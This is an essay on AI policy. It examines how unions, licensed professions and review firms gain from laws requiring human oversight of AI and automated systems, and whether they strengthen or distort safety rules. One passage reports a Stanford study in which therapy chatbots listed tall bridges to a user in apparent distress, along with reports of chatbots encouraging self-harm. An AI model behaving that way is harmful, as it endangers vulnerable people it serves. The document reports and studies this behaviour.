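# Interest Groups That Depend on Humans Staying in Control of AI, and Their Effect on Safety Rules

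## Rules that require a human, and the groups paid to meet them

Many laws, licences and contracts contain human requirements, which are terms that require a person to perform, approve, supervise or sign for work that a machine could do. A federal rule in the United States requires freight trains to carry a second crew member, and several states require a person to take part in the decision before a health insurer can refuse a claim. Some human requirements are older than the computer, while legislatures wrote others in the past two years with artificial intelligence in mind.

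People and firms earn money by meeting rules that require a human, which gives them a reason to defend those rules whether or not the rules make anyone safer. But people who have done a job for twenty years tend to know where a machine will go wrong at it, so a group can have money at stake and still be right. Writers on AI policy disagree about how much weight to give each of these facts. Some think these occupations use safety as a cover for protecting their incomes. Others see them as one of the few organised forces that will insist on a check before a machine acts. Still others would keep or drop each requirement based on the evidence for it.

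### Where the person stands

An autonomous AI system completes a task without a person deciding or approving each case. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy by degree, as the extent to which an agent's designers built it to work without its user's involvement. On that definition, autonomy is a design choice that can change while the system's abilities stay the same. The same model can draft a refund for a clerk to approve or send the money itself. A legislature can therefore restrict autonomy without limiting capability, and most rules that require a human do this.

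The usual vocabulary comes from control engineering. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By 2012 Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation, was using three terms for weapons, and the same three now serve for software:

- With a human in the loop, a person must decide or approve before the machine's output takes effect. The armed robot fires only on a human command.
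- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without a person's input. Usage is a little looser for office software, where *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) allows for "occasional guidance".

A system with a human on the loop already counts as autonomous by the definition above, since nobody approves each case. The practical test is whether work continues when the person does nothing, as it does with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop. The difference affects employment as well as safety, because approving every case takes labour in proportion to the number of cases, while one person at a dashboard can watch a great many.

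Whether a person counts as in the loop or on the loop depends on how the process is defined, though. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the next vehicle. DiNapoli wants the Defense Department to stop using the loop as a standard, partly because the phrase doesn't specify how much the person has to contribute. A rule that requires only a human in the loop leaves room for nominal review, which satisfies the rule on paper but has little chance of catching an error.

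People also put humans in the loop when no law requires it. In a public collection of instructions for coding agents, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* found a human approval step in 36 percent of cases, concentrated where an action was destructive, financial or external, or touched a live system. It seems developers already include some human checks where a mistake could do serious damage. A rule requiring a human makes a difference only where developers would otherwise check less or not at all.

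### Five things the law reserves for people

*Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sorts American rules that require a human by what they reserve for a person.

- Who may act. An occupational licence is government permission without which a person may not lawfully do a defined kind of work, and a machine cannot qualify for one. North Carolina licenses land surveyors, and a federal court upheld the state's restriction on drone operators whose maps and models counted as unlicensed surveying.
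- Who must be present. US freight trains must have two crew members on board, where European countries have gone to one.
- Who decides. An AI system may summarise all of the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
- Who controls the machine. Automation does much of the flying on a commercial aircraft, which must still have a pilot and a copilot.
- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers have to certify regulatory filings, and a broker-dealer has to supervise its trading algorithms.

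About a fifth of all jobs need formal certification, by Rinehart's count, and states keep adding rules that require a human. Rhode Island now requires grocery shops to keep one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts, and in the past year seven states passed laws requiring human involvement in insurance coverage or reimbursement decisions. The rail industry challenged the two-person crew rule as government overreach, but a divided federal appeals court upheld it, finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had reasonably justified the rule on safety grounds, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*.

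Rinehart regards the licence as the strongest form of exclusion. For the people concerned, the number of hours of paid work a rule creates matters at least as much. A crew rule requires a full shift for every train that runs. A rule about who decides requires only the time the decision takes, which can be a few minutes. A rule about who bears responsibility may require only a single signature covering thousands of machine decisions. A legislature could therefore turn a rule about presence into a rule about responsibility and remove nearly all of the jobs while still keeping a human answerable. Unions would probably fight hard over which form a requirement takes, and safety advocates would probably care about it for quite different reasons.

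### Four kinds of state bill

Most of the recent activity is in state legislatures. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, surveys the bills from a position friendly to labour and sorts them into four types. The survey and *Human-by-Law* describe much the same thing in opposite tones, with Rinehart writing of "systemic human privilege" and Khan of "a hard-won victory against the pressures of total automation". The bills cluster in healthcare, education, the public sector, journalism, critical infrastructure and criminal justice. Some forbid a business from "solely relying" on AI, while others require "oversight", "review" or "meaningful review", or require a human to be the "final" decision-maker.

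Simple human review is the least demanding type of requirement. Khan's example is a 2025 criminal justice law in the Virginia Code (2025), which forbids any decision on pre-trial release, prosecution, sentencing or parole "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The same passage leaves the decision itself to the judge or other responsible official, so it requires more than a quick review. Other bills of this type require less. Some only make a company report whether a person took part. Others excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI once somebody has reviewed the document, so, as Khan points out, a business can avoid disclosure with a cursory review.

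Worker-in-command bills give workers authority over the machine, often through a right to "reject, modify, and override" its output. The Right to Override Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let healthcare workers override software when, in their professional judgment, it is wrong for the patient. SB 1011, a California bill on critical infrastructure, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier draft also banned performance targets that might push workers to agree with the model.

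Liability is contentious because the person who signs may also take the blame, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". California's AB 2575 would have shielded healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He signed AB 1979, which keeps licensed professionals as the decision-makers in clinical practice. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by the clinician Azra Bihorac, notes that clinicians keep the judgment, but the protections for those who disagree with the algorithm did not become law.

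A third group of bills gives more weight to a person's own evaluation. California's SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A Washington bill on school discipline similarly requires an independent human investigation before a school acts on a score or prediction about a student.

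The remaining type of rule reserves whole tasks for people. Illinois's SB 3702 would bar AI from some nursing tasks, including assessments, care plans and decisions on triage or discharge. The bill has stalled, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that it went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. Texas did pass a law of this kind, SB 815, in 2025. It forbids the agents who review medical claims from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", meaning a finding against the patient. The word "partly" rules out having software do most of the work and a person confirm it. According to an analysis for the Texas Legislature, software may still handle administrative support and fraud detection. California has gone further in some workplaces, with new laws that prevent the state university system from replacing faculty with AI and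 require public school employees to be people.

These types of rule differ in how much they cost employers, and therefore in how much they are worth to workers. A reviewer can satisfy a bare requirement of "involvement" in seconds. Corroborating a dismissal means reading a file and perhaps making some calls, and a task reserved for humans is a whole job. Texas and California enacted some of the more demanding bills, but Illinois's stalled and AB 2575 was vetoed.

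### Who earns what

Some groups sell their own labour under these rules, while others sell products or services to the employers who have to comply. The table shows what each group is paid for and what would happen to that income, other things equal, if an autonomous system took over the task.

| Group | What others pay it for | If the person leaves the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed professions | Doing or signing work that nobody may do without the licence | Loses the fees that the licence protects |
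| Operators' unions | Members' hours at the controls or on board; the union itself lives on dues | Loses jobs, and then dues |
| Inspectors | Examining track, vehicles, buildings or equipment | Loses work as sensors take over the rounds |
| Reviewers and outsourced review firms | Checking individual decisions, by the case or by the hour | Loses the work outright |
| Compliance vendors | Records, software and training to show that a client met a rule | Changes little while some rule still demands proof |
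| Certifiers, including auditors | Judging whether a whole system or company meets a standard | May gain, if the law asks for a certificate |
| Software firms that charge per user | A subscription for each employee who logs in | Loses subscriptions, unless it changes its pricing |

The row for licensed professions combines the interests of individual members with those of the profession as a whole, and the two can differ. A professional who may lawfully sign for a machine's work can serve more clients in a day and might earn more, while the profession as a whole could need fewer members. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lawyers may not fully hand over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. This new rule restrains individual lawyers who would like to delegate, but it keeps the work inside the profession.

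Unions are on record as campaigning for rules that benefit them. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) published the sponsors of the bills that Newsom signed in September 2026. The Federation and the Teamsters sponsored SB 947, and the California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979. The faculty union backed the ban on replacing university teachers, the teachers' union backed the rule for schools, and the Communications Workers of America backed a law that gives customers a human representative within fifteen minutes of asking for one. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that labour leaders pressed for nine AI bills, of which they won seven, and said that the outcome would affect their support for any presidential run by Newsom.

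That is a clear case of organised pressure, though the unions may not have wanted only to protect jobs. Two of the signed bills restrict surveillance, one of them in workplace bathrooms, and neither requires employers to keep anyone employed. Professional associations have also lobbied, though in a less targeted way. Khan finds them in the broad coalitions behind many of these bills, alongside consumer groups and civil society organisations, and notes that labour did not put many of the bills forward.

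The case for calling review firms, compliance vendors, certifiers and software companies interested parties rests on how they charge. This suggests which rules they would like, but doesn't show that they asked for any. None of them appears among the sponsors on the California Federation of Labor Unions' list, but a union's press release would be unlikely to name them.

The way a group charges also determines which rules suit it, and different rules suit reviewers and certifiers. A reviewer's income depends on the number of decisions, the share that a human must see, and the pay for each. Autonomy pushes that share towards zero, and no growth in the number of decisions makes up for it. A certifier's income depends on the number of systems, the share that need a certificate, and the fee. Autonomy doesn't reduce any of these and may increase the first two, because a legislature that stops requiring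 human review will often want some other assurance instead. A law that says "no person need approve each case, provided that an accredited body has certified the system" would put reviewers out of work and create demand for certifiers. Both groups might testify in favour of "oversight" at the same hearing and mean incompatible things by it. Whether certifiers check well is a separate question, which the evidence on auditing bears on.

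### Why the reviewers organise

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard explanation of which groups organise. A favourable rule benefits everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to get it, so each member has a reason to leave the effort to others. In a small group with a lot at stake, at least one member's share of the gain is large enough to justify the effort. In a large group where each member stands to gain only a little, this is rarely true, even if the total gain is enormous.

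As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a law requires human review of some service, and that 10,000 reviewers do the work at $90,000 a year each. Their wages total $900 million a year. If the firms pass the whole cost on to 50 million customers, each customer pays $18 a year.

Suppose someone proposes to repeal the law. A reviewer could lose up to $90,000 a year, which is 5,000 times the $18 a customer would save. Most people who lose a job find another, so the actual loss is usually smaller. If the next best job pays $60,000, the reviewer loses $30,000 a year, still more than 1,600 times the customer's saving. Some or all of that $30,000 may be rent, meaning the extra income a group earns because a rule limits competition. A campaign to keep the law might cost $5 million, or $500 per reviewer, which is a sensible amount to spend to protect $30,000 a year. The customers could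 match that sum with ten cents each, but somebody would have to find them, explain the rule and collect the money, and a customer who spends one evening reading about the bill has probably used more than $18 worth of time.

Ten thousand reviewers are not a small group in Olson's sense, and any one of them could keep the $500 and hope that the others pay. Olson argued that large groups organise when an existing body gives members a separate reason to belong. A union that bargains over wages and handles grievances can lobby as a by-product, and so can a handful of review firms that together employ all the reviewers. Without a union or a few large employers, reviewers might well lobby as little as the customers do.

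The other complication is that the companies that initially pay the $900 million are also few and well organised. In California, the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, as Xinhua reported. The national AFL-CIO complained of a massive corporate lobbying campaign against the package. So the contest was between two concentrated interests, with the customers absent. The companies should have much less reason to fight a rule that also binds all their competitors, because each can then pass the cost on by raising its price by $18 without losing business to the others.

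Whether the review is worth $18 depends on how many errors the reviewers catch and how much harm those errors would have done. If an uncaught error costs a customer $50,000 and the reviewers stop one for every 1,000 customers, which is five a year for each reviewer, the review is worth $50 to the average customer, and repealing the law would be a mistake. If they stop one for every 100,000 customers, the review is worth 50 cents, and the law wastes nearly all of the money. The reviewers' pay, the $500 contributions and the customers' silence are the same in both cases, and the testimony at the hearing might be word for word the same. An observer who knows only that a group is fighting for its income can't tell which case this is until somebody counts the errors.

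### What organised groups do to rules

Olson's theory explains who turns up. Three further ideas describe what happens to the rules once they do.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the group it oversees, or another organised interest, instead of the public. The Chicago economist George Stigler set out the theory in 1971 and used occupational licensing as one of his cases. According to a summary by R Street, another free-market think tank, small organised groups get the rules they want by strategically lobbying legislators, especially those on the committees that oversee their industry. These groups also benefit from their detailed knowledge. An official deciding how many people a train needs will end up asking those who run trains, and both the railway and the union will have prepared an answer.

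Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that groups that profit from a rule seldom win it alone. Laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays had the support of Baptists, who argued publicly against drink, and of bootleggers, who made money selling it when the shops were shut. R Street applies the idea to AI, but casts large AI developers as the bootleggers. Safety advocates make the moral case, and incumbents gain because compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. The idea also fits a reviewers' union, with patients' groups or AI safety organisations as the Baptists. R Street adds that such alliances need not be cynical, since people in an industry may share the advocates' worries. Its preferred remedy, private standards and competing private providers of governance, would also create a lot of work for certifiers.

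Yandle's frame works better as a prediction of where an alliance will split than as the accusation it is sometimes used to make, since somebody profits from nearly every rule, including good ones. People who support human review for the sake of safety should accept any substitute that works as well, such as a better automatic check or a certified system, while people who support it for the income should reject one. As long as human review is the only safeguard available, nobody can tell the two groups apart, and the supporters themselves may not know which group they belong to.

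The political scientist Paul Pierson developed the idea of policy feedback in the 1990s. It holds that rules are products of politics and also change the politics that follows. A rule gives some people income and organisation, and leads them to think of themselves as a group. They then defend the rule, and often extend it. This is a reason to expect that a rule requiring a human will be harder to repeal than it was to pass, since the future reviewers don't know who they are until the law exists, and afterwards they rely on the income it gives them.

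California's law on dismissals is still at an early stage of this process. The unions behind SB 947 existed long before it and had already lost once, when Newsom vetoed a previous version in 2025. Feedback theory predicts that employers who rely on automated systems will next need people to corroborate dismissals and records to show that they did it, and that those who supply either will have a stake in a law they had no part in passing. The unions are also looking beyond California. The AFL-CIO has a task force of state federations on AI, and on the day of the signing its co-chair from Massachusetts called on that state to act next.

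## The view that these groups distort safety rules

Most people who hold this view accept that a profession may lobby for its income, but they object to it doing so through a safety regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues against a single national regulator for AI. Ball, then a fellow of the free-market Mercatus Center, sees the larger danger in lobbying by other groups whose income AI threatens, rather than in the usual worry that AI companies would capture their own regulator. Ball thinks technology companies have shown unusually little interest in rules that keep out competitors. The threatened groups include people in education, healthcare, finance, law, the media and many other white-collar professions, and some of them have among the most powerful lobbies in American politics.

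A general regulator would be a "legal chokepoint" because all of these groups could lobby it at once. They could ask it to slow AI development, or to require that licensed human professionals review any AI output that competes with their profession's work. Ball grants that the groups have a "legitimate right" to argue for this. But weighing a profession's income against the public's savings is a political decision, and Ball wants elected legislators to make it openly instead of leaving it to a supposedly technical agency.

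Legislators have been willing to side with the professions. Texas and California passed their rules on claims reviewers, clinicians and teachers without any AI regulator to lobby, and Ball's example of licensed review comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate. So the outcome Ball fears doesn't require a central regulator. A regulator could still make that outcome harder to see, because a governor has to sign or veto a bill in public, while few people follow the drafting of an agency's guidance.

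In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws a similar conclusion from history. People marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that tend to entrench incumbents. As in R Street's account, these incumbents are mostly large technology companies. Dickinson's main example is their role in softening California's 2018 privacy law.

In Dickinson's history, paid human operators first appear with the lift. Elisha Otis demonstrated a reliable safety brake in 1854, but in 1901 Minnesota still required licensed attendants to operate lifts in cities of more than 50,000 people. A year later, a St Paul newspaper reported that the operators' union had signed up 90 percent of the city's lift attendants and next planned to stop unlicensed people from operating lifts. The operators thought this would benefit the public as well as themselves. Dickinson gives no accident figures for lifts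 with and without a licensed attendant, so they may have been right. Dickinson prefers to rely on general law, such as the duty to take reasonable care, which courts were already applying to lifts in the 1890s.

### The argument in four steps

Taken together, the argument runs like this:

1. The group defines safety as its own presence. The rule names a kind of person instead of an acceptable rate of error, so a machine can't satisfy it however well it performs.
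2. The regulator relies on the group's expertise, which Dickinson thinks is almost unavoidable with new technology.
3. The costs fall on people who go unserved. Somebody injured by a machine can complain or sue. Somebody who went without because the licensed service cost too much may never learn that a cheaper one was possible, and nobody counts them.
4. The rule outlives its reason. An attendant who stops a lift by hand needs some skill, but the same rule makes little sense for a lift that stops itself.

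All of this can happen without anyone lying. The weakest step in the argument is probably the first, because a rule about who must be present is sensible when nobody can measure performance in advance. The argument therefore needs cases in which somebody measured performance, or could have, and the profession still got the rule it wanted.

### Two licensing boards in North Carolina

The dental board is the critics' strongest example. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, according to a DePaul College of Law brief on the case, and other dentists elected them. In 2003, people without dental licences began whitening teeth in malls and salons for less than dentists charged. According to the Federalist Society, dentists complained, and the board sent 47 cease-and-desist letters to 29 providers. The providers stopped, and companies that made and distributed whitening products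 left the state.

ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board* reports that state law did not specify whether whitening teeth counts as dentistry. The board said it had acted in consumers' interests, but the US Supreme Court noted that few of the dentists' complaints had warned of harm to customers and that most were about low prices. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had found a good deal of evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe.

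On 25 February 2015 the Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. Under the rule, as the law firm Mintz (2015) summarises it, people who work in a market can't claim a state's immunity from antitrust law when they regulate that market, unless the state actively supervises them. The American Dental Association (2014) and the American Medical Association had filed a brief supporting the board. The board's supporters argued that states need practitioners' knowledge, and that practitioners would refuse to serve if they risked antitrust suits. The point about expertise is fair, but it doesn't explain the complaints about prices. The profession's opposition drove other providers out of the market for years on very little evidence of danger, and a competition regulator had to step in to reverse this. The Court left North Carolina free to pass a law reserving whitening for dentists.

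The state's surveying board had a stronger argument. Michael Jones ran a one-man drone business and offered aerial maps on which customers could measure distances. In December 2018 the board told him that he might be surveying without a licence. Jones added a disclaimer to his website and invited the board to correct the wording, according to 360 Virtual Drone Services' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), his company's appeal to the Supreme Court. The board replied that no disclaimer would be enough, and warned of a possible criminal prosecution. It treated an aerial photograph as a survey even if all it added was a scale bar. To get a licence, Jones would have needed to pass at least two exams and have nine years' experience under a licensed surveyor, or seven years and an apprenticeship.

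North Carolina did not require surveyors to have a licence until 1959, and the first version of the requirement dealt mainly with property boundaries. Legislators added mapping and measurement from photographs in 1998, years before small businesses could buy a capable drone. The Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represented Jones, says the board has sent warnings to at least half a dozen drone operators since 2018.

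The harm at issue was financial. Jones's own expert accepted that a faulty map could lead a client to order the wrong amount of fencing, or cause trouble with the neighbours. The federal appeals court pointed to a Massachusetts case in which owners had to remove part of a building that crossed a boundary by 13.2 inches. Jones said he never claimed to establish legal boundaries, though he had drawn rough property lines on some customers' photographs.

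The court required only a reasonable fit between the licence requirement and a substantial public interest. It held that the state need not produce specific evidence of one, so nobody had to show that drone maps were less accurate than surveyors' maps. It also accepted that a disclaimer might have been enough in Jones's case. Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rejects NC drone company owner’s licensing dispute* reports that North Carolina's lawyers responded that the law protects consumers from people without the training to measure land accurately. Jones's expert thought that customers should look out for themselves, but the judges found that the Constitution did not require a state to agree.

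The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026. According to MG+M's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026), Jones asked it to reconsider on 15 May, relying on a recent ruling that protected what counsellors say to their clients. In Mississippi, by contrast, the surveying board gave up a similar case after a different appeals court ruled against it in 2020.

The board's power to prosecute clearly determined the outcome for Jones. It is unknown whether that power also protected anyone. An inexpensive test would be to fly a drone over points that surveyors have already measured and compare the distances. There is less evidence of self-interest here than in the dental case, because the published record does not show many surveyors complaining about prices.

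### A sedation machine and an online eye test

Johnson & Johnson built Sedasys to give propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to healthy adults during colonoscopies and similar examinations. The machine tracked the patient's breathing and oxygen, periodically prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and cut the dose if the patient did not respond. The examining doctor and a nurse could run it without an anaesthesiologist. According to press reports, it cost about $150 per procedure, while an anaesthesiologist could add $600 to $2,000.

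In the main trial, Pambianco and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual older sedatives. Sedasys patients spent less time short of oxygen, and 5.8 percent had an adverse event, against 8.7 percent in the comparison group. But the comparison group didn't get propofol from an anaesthesiologist, the service Sedasys threatened to replace. The trial was also too small to rule out rare disasters. If none of 500 patients dies, the true death rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000, a terrible rate for a routine colonoscopy.

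The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed the machine. Its members pointed out that propofol can quickly take a patient from light sedation to general anaesthesia, and that no drug reverses it. Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 8 to 2 for approval in 2009, but the agency refused it in 2010. It approved the machine in 2013, on condition that an anaesthesia professional be immediately available to help.

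Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it. The machine could give only light sedation, and many doctors had come to prefer deeper sedation for these examinations. Insurers often paid for the anaesthesiologist anyway, so a clinic that switched might not keep the savings. The profession may have helped to delay Sedasys by about three years and to secure a condition that made it less attractive, but the agency also had its own safety concerns. People who cite Sedasys as a case of doctors defeating an automated rival tend not to mention that it sold poorly.

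Customers of Opternative, a Chicago company, tested their own sight online with a computer and a phone, and from the start an eye doctor reviewed the results before writing a prescription. The American Optometric Association complained to the FDA in 2016. That year, with the optometrists' support, South Carolina's legislature passed a bill banning prescriptions based only on such a test. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill, saying it protected a single industry, and the legislature overrode her veto.

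Optometrists replied, correctly, that besides producing a prescription, a visit can reveal glaucoma or damage from diabetes before the patient notices anything. How much this matters depends on how many people would skip a full examination because they can renew their glasses online, and on how many of them have an undetected disease. The accuracy of online tests is easier to assess. Wisse and colleagues (2019) tried a different company's web test on 100 Dutch adults aged 18 to 40, and found that it measured sharpness of vision about as well as a clinic did, but was less reliable for long-sighted people's prescriptions.

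In South Carolina, the profession's campaign decided the matter. Elsewhere, the larger obstacle was the FDA, which warned the company in 2017 that it was selling a medical device without clearance. The company, by then called Visibly, withdrew the test in 2019. In 2022 the agency cleared a new version, which measures only the sharpness of vision and only in adults aged 22 to 40. The agency's approach seems better than South Carolina's because it let the company qualify by producing evidence.

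### AI therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois became one of the first states to restrict AI therapy. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The bill's supporters included groups whose members sell the service it reserves for licensed professionals. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for it, and counsellors' associations supported it.

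They also had real evidence of danger. In a study led from Stanford, Moore and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots situations that a therapist might face. In one, a user who had just lost a job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and some bots listed bridges. The researchers also tested therapists, who did much better overall than the bots. Supporters of the bill also pointed to reports that chatbots had encouraged people in crisis to harm themselves.

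There was also evidence of benefit. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Half got the bot for four weeks and half went on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by 51 percent on average among those with the bot, clearly more than in the waiting-list group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial tested a bot with a human on the loop. Because it compared the bot with no treatment, it is weak evidence of how the bot would compare with a therapist. For many people, however, no treatment is the realistic alternative, since more than 100 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classes as short of mental health professionals.

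The Illinois law doesn't distinguish between tested and untested therapy bots. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a general-purpose chatbot can still discuss a user's depression if it isn't marketed as a therapist. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Ash, an app designed for therapy, had closed to users in Illinois and was telling them that the law didn't restrict more dangerous chatbots. That criticism seems right, though Ash's maker has an interest in making it. A law designed only for safety would probably have let bots qualify in some way, such as through a trial with staff watching for emergencies.

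It is harder to judge how much the associations' support mattered. Alarming stories about chatbots were in the news all year, so legislators might well have acted without any lobbying. If the associations had any influence, it is more likely to show in the form of the law, which protects a licensed occupation instead of setting a standard of care.

### What licensing does to price, access and quality

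Five cases can't show what usually happens, particularly when critics of licensing chose most of them. Economists have studied licensing for decades, mostly by comparing states that license an occupation with states that don't, or by following what happens when a state changes its rules.

Prices generally go up under stricter licensing. A 2015 White House review found higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, and better quality in only 2 of 12. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) examined the dental records of 464 new Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with stricter or looser licensing of dentists. The recruits from strict states had no better teeth, although dentists there charged more.

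The rules on nurse practitioners are a closer parallel to AI, because they often require a doctor to supervise or sign off on the work. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) compared states before and after they let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision. The price of a routine child check-up fell by between 3 and 16 percent, while infant deaths and malpractice premiums showed no change. Doctors' pay fell slightly and nurses' pay rose, as one would expect if the supervision rule had given doctors some extra income by limiting competition.

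Customers don't seem to value licences much either, at least when they have other information. Farronato and colleagues (2020) studied an online marketplace for home repairs, where a tradesperson's profile showed a licence only once the platform had verified it. Customers' choices hardly changed when the licence appeared, but responded strongly to prices and reviews. Places with stricter licensing had fewer bids and higher prices, and their customers were no more satisfied. Reviews work less well for hidden or delayed harms, such as a missed case of glaucoma, than for visible ones, such as a badly painted wall.

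Kleiner and Soltas (2023) provide the broadest estimate of access, comparing occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages but reduced employment in the occupation by more than a quarter. Customers thought the licensed service was better, which offset about 80 percent of the price increase. Overall, licensing reduced the occupation's combined value to workers and customers by about 12 percent, and workers bore most of the loss through the time they spent qualifying.

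A few studies do find that licensing saves lives. Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared American states that began licensing midwives at different dates in the early twentieth century, and found that licensing cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. Licensing seems most likely to help when training varies enormously and mistakes can kill, as was true of midwives at the time.

On this evidence, the critics are mostly right about prices and access, and often right about quality. But the comparisons are possible only for occupations whose rules differ between states. Every state licenses doctors, so the research can't show what would happen if a state stopped. The studies also compare human workers with each other, and an AI system might fail in ways that a less qualified person wouldn't.

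### Who gains when AI may act alone

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School, have modelled something close to the economy-wide effect of a human requirement. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), each person can solve some share of the problems that come up at work, and someone who gets stuck can pay a more knowledgeable adviser for help. AI also has a level of knowledge, and computing power is plentiful. Autonomous AI can do any of the jobs, including working alone or taking orders from a human expert. Non-autonomous AI can only advise a person.

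As a hypothetical example, suppose there are equal numbers of experts and novices. Experts can solve 90 percent of problems, novices can solve 20 percent, and the AI can solve 60 percent. Answering a question takes half as long as attempting a problem, and each solved problem is worth 1.

Without AI, novices can't solve 80 percent of the problems they attempt, and they take those to an expert. This uses 0.4 of an expert's time for each problem a novice attempts. An expert working alone would earn 0.90, so that time costs 0.36. The novice keeps the remaining 0.54 of the 0.90 that they produce together.

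If AI may only advise, it has no other use, so competition drives the price of its advice to zero. A novice with free advice solves 60 percent of problems and earns 0.60. The expert knows more than the AI, so its advice doesn't help, and the expert still earns 0.90.

If AI may act alone, each unit of computing power can earn 0.60 by working, so its advice is no longer free. The novice pays 0.24 for it and keeps 0.36. The expert can now supervise five AI workers, which pass the expert the 40 percent of problems they can't solve. Together they produce 4.50, the computing power costs 3.00, and the expert keeps 1.50.

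| | Novice earns | Expert earns | Total for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.44 |
| AI may only advise | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| AI may act alone | 0.36 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

In the last case, the owners of the computing power also earn something. Ide and Talamàs find the same pattern in their general model, where autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people most and non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable most. Total output in the model is higher with autonomy because an autonomous system can still give advice, so allowing autonomy adds options without removing any.

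A rule that keeps a human in the loop would therefore reduce output, as the critics say, but it could also protect the people with the least to sell. The model can't be used to judge whether the rule would improve safety, because it counts an unsolved problem as zero output and leaves out harm such as a patient's death from a wrong dose of propofol.

The model also makes the behaviour of the licensed professions look a little odd, because their members are mostly experts, who ought to benefit from supervising machines. Some may expect AI to overtake them, which would put them in the novice's position, and others may be defending the licence itself. Advice-only AI helps novices because they can act on the advice, which is roughly what Jones was doing with his drone and mapping software. A rule that only requires a human to decide would let him carry on, but requiring that human to be licensed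 takes away the novice's gain as well as the machine's autonomy.

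## The view that these groups make safety rules stronger

People who defend these groups rarely deny that unions want to protect jobs. Khan calls human review both "a vital protection for workers" who could lose their jobs and a safeguard against machine errors. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters have made both arguments against Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). One of the union's locals backs a state bill that would require autonomous vehicles to carry a human safety operator who can intervene during the ride. A critic would say that jobs are the real reason, but a supporter might answer that without jobs at stake, no one would keep arguing for the operator.

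Supporters make arguments about politics, information and independence, all of which imply that these groups lead to fewer accidents and errors. They also make a structural argument about who holds power.

### Why supporters expect better rules

The political argument starts from Mancur Olson's point that people with little at stake stay silent, even about a rule that is worth more to them than it costs. If the reviewers don't defend such a rule, the companies that pay for it may face no organised opposition when they try to weaken it.

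Opinion polls offer some support for this view. *New Polling*, from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, reports that more than 90 percent of working people want job and privacy protections from AI. The Stand, a labour news site, reports that human oversight, transparency and a voice for workers each had more than 72 percent support, with Democrats and Republicans only three to six points apart. The federation campaigns for these rules, and agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. But supporters argue that mild agreement among millions of people rarely produces a law on its own. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, sees a void in both parties on AI. Where Congress and regulators fail to act, she wants unions to use bargaining and strikes, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Some AI safety advocates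 have also joined the unions' campaign, including the Future of Life Institute, which signed a union-backed letter to Congress (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026).

The informational argument is that people who do a job see failures that developers and regulators miss. Khan finds that unions and professional associations defend the right to override a machine by arguing that front-line workers have instincts about things its data doesn't capture. A nurse who sees that a patient looks grey can correct a dose that the software based on yesterday's blood test. But if the nurse doesn't report the correction, the developer may never learn that the software was wrong.

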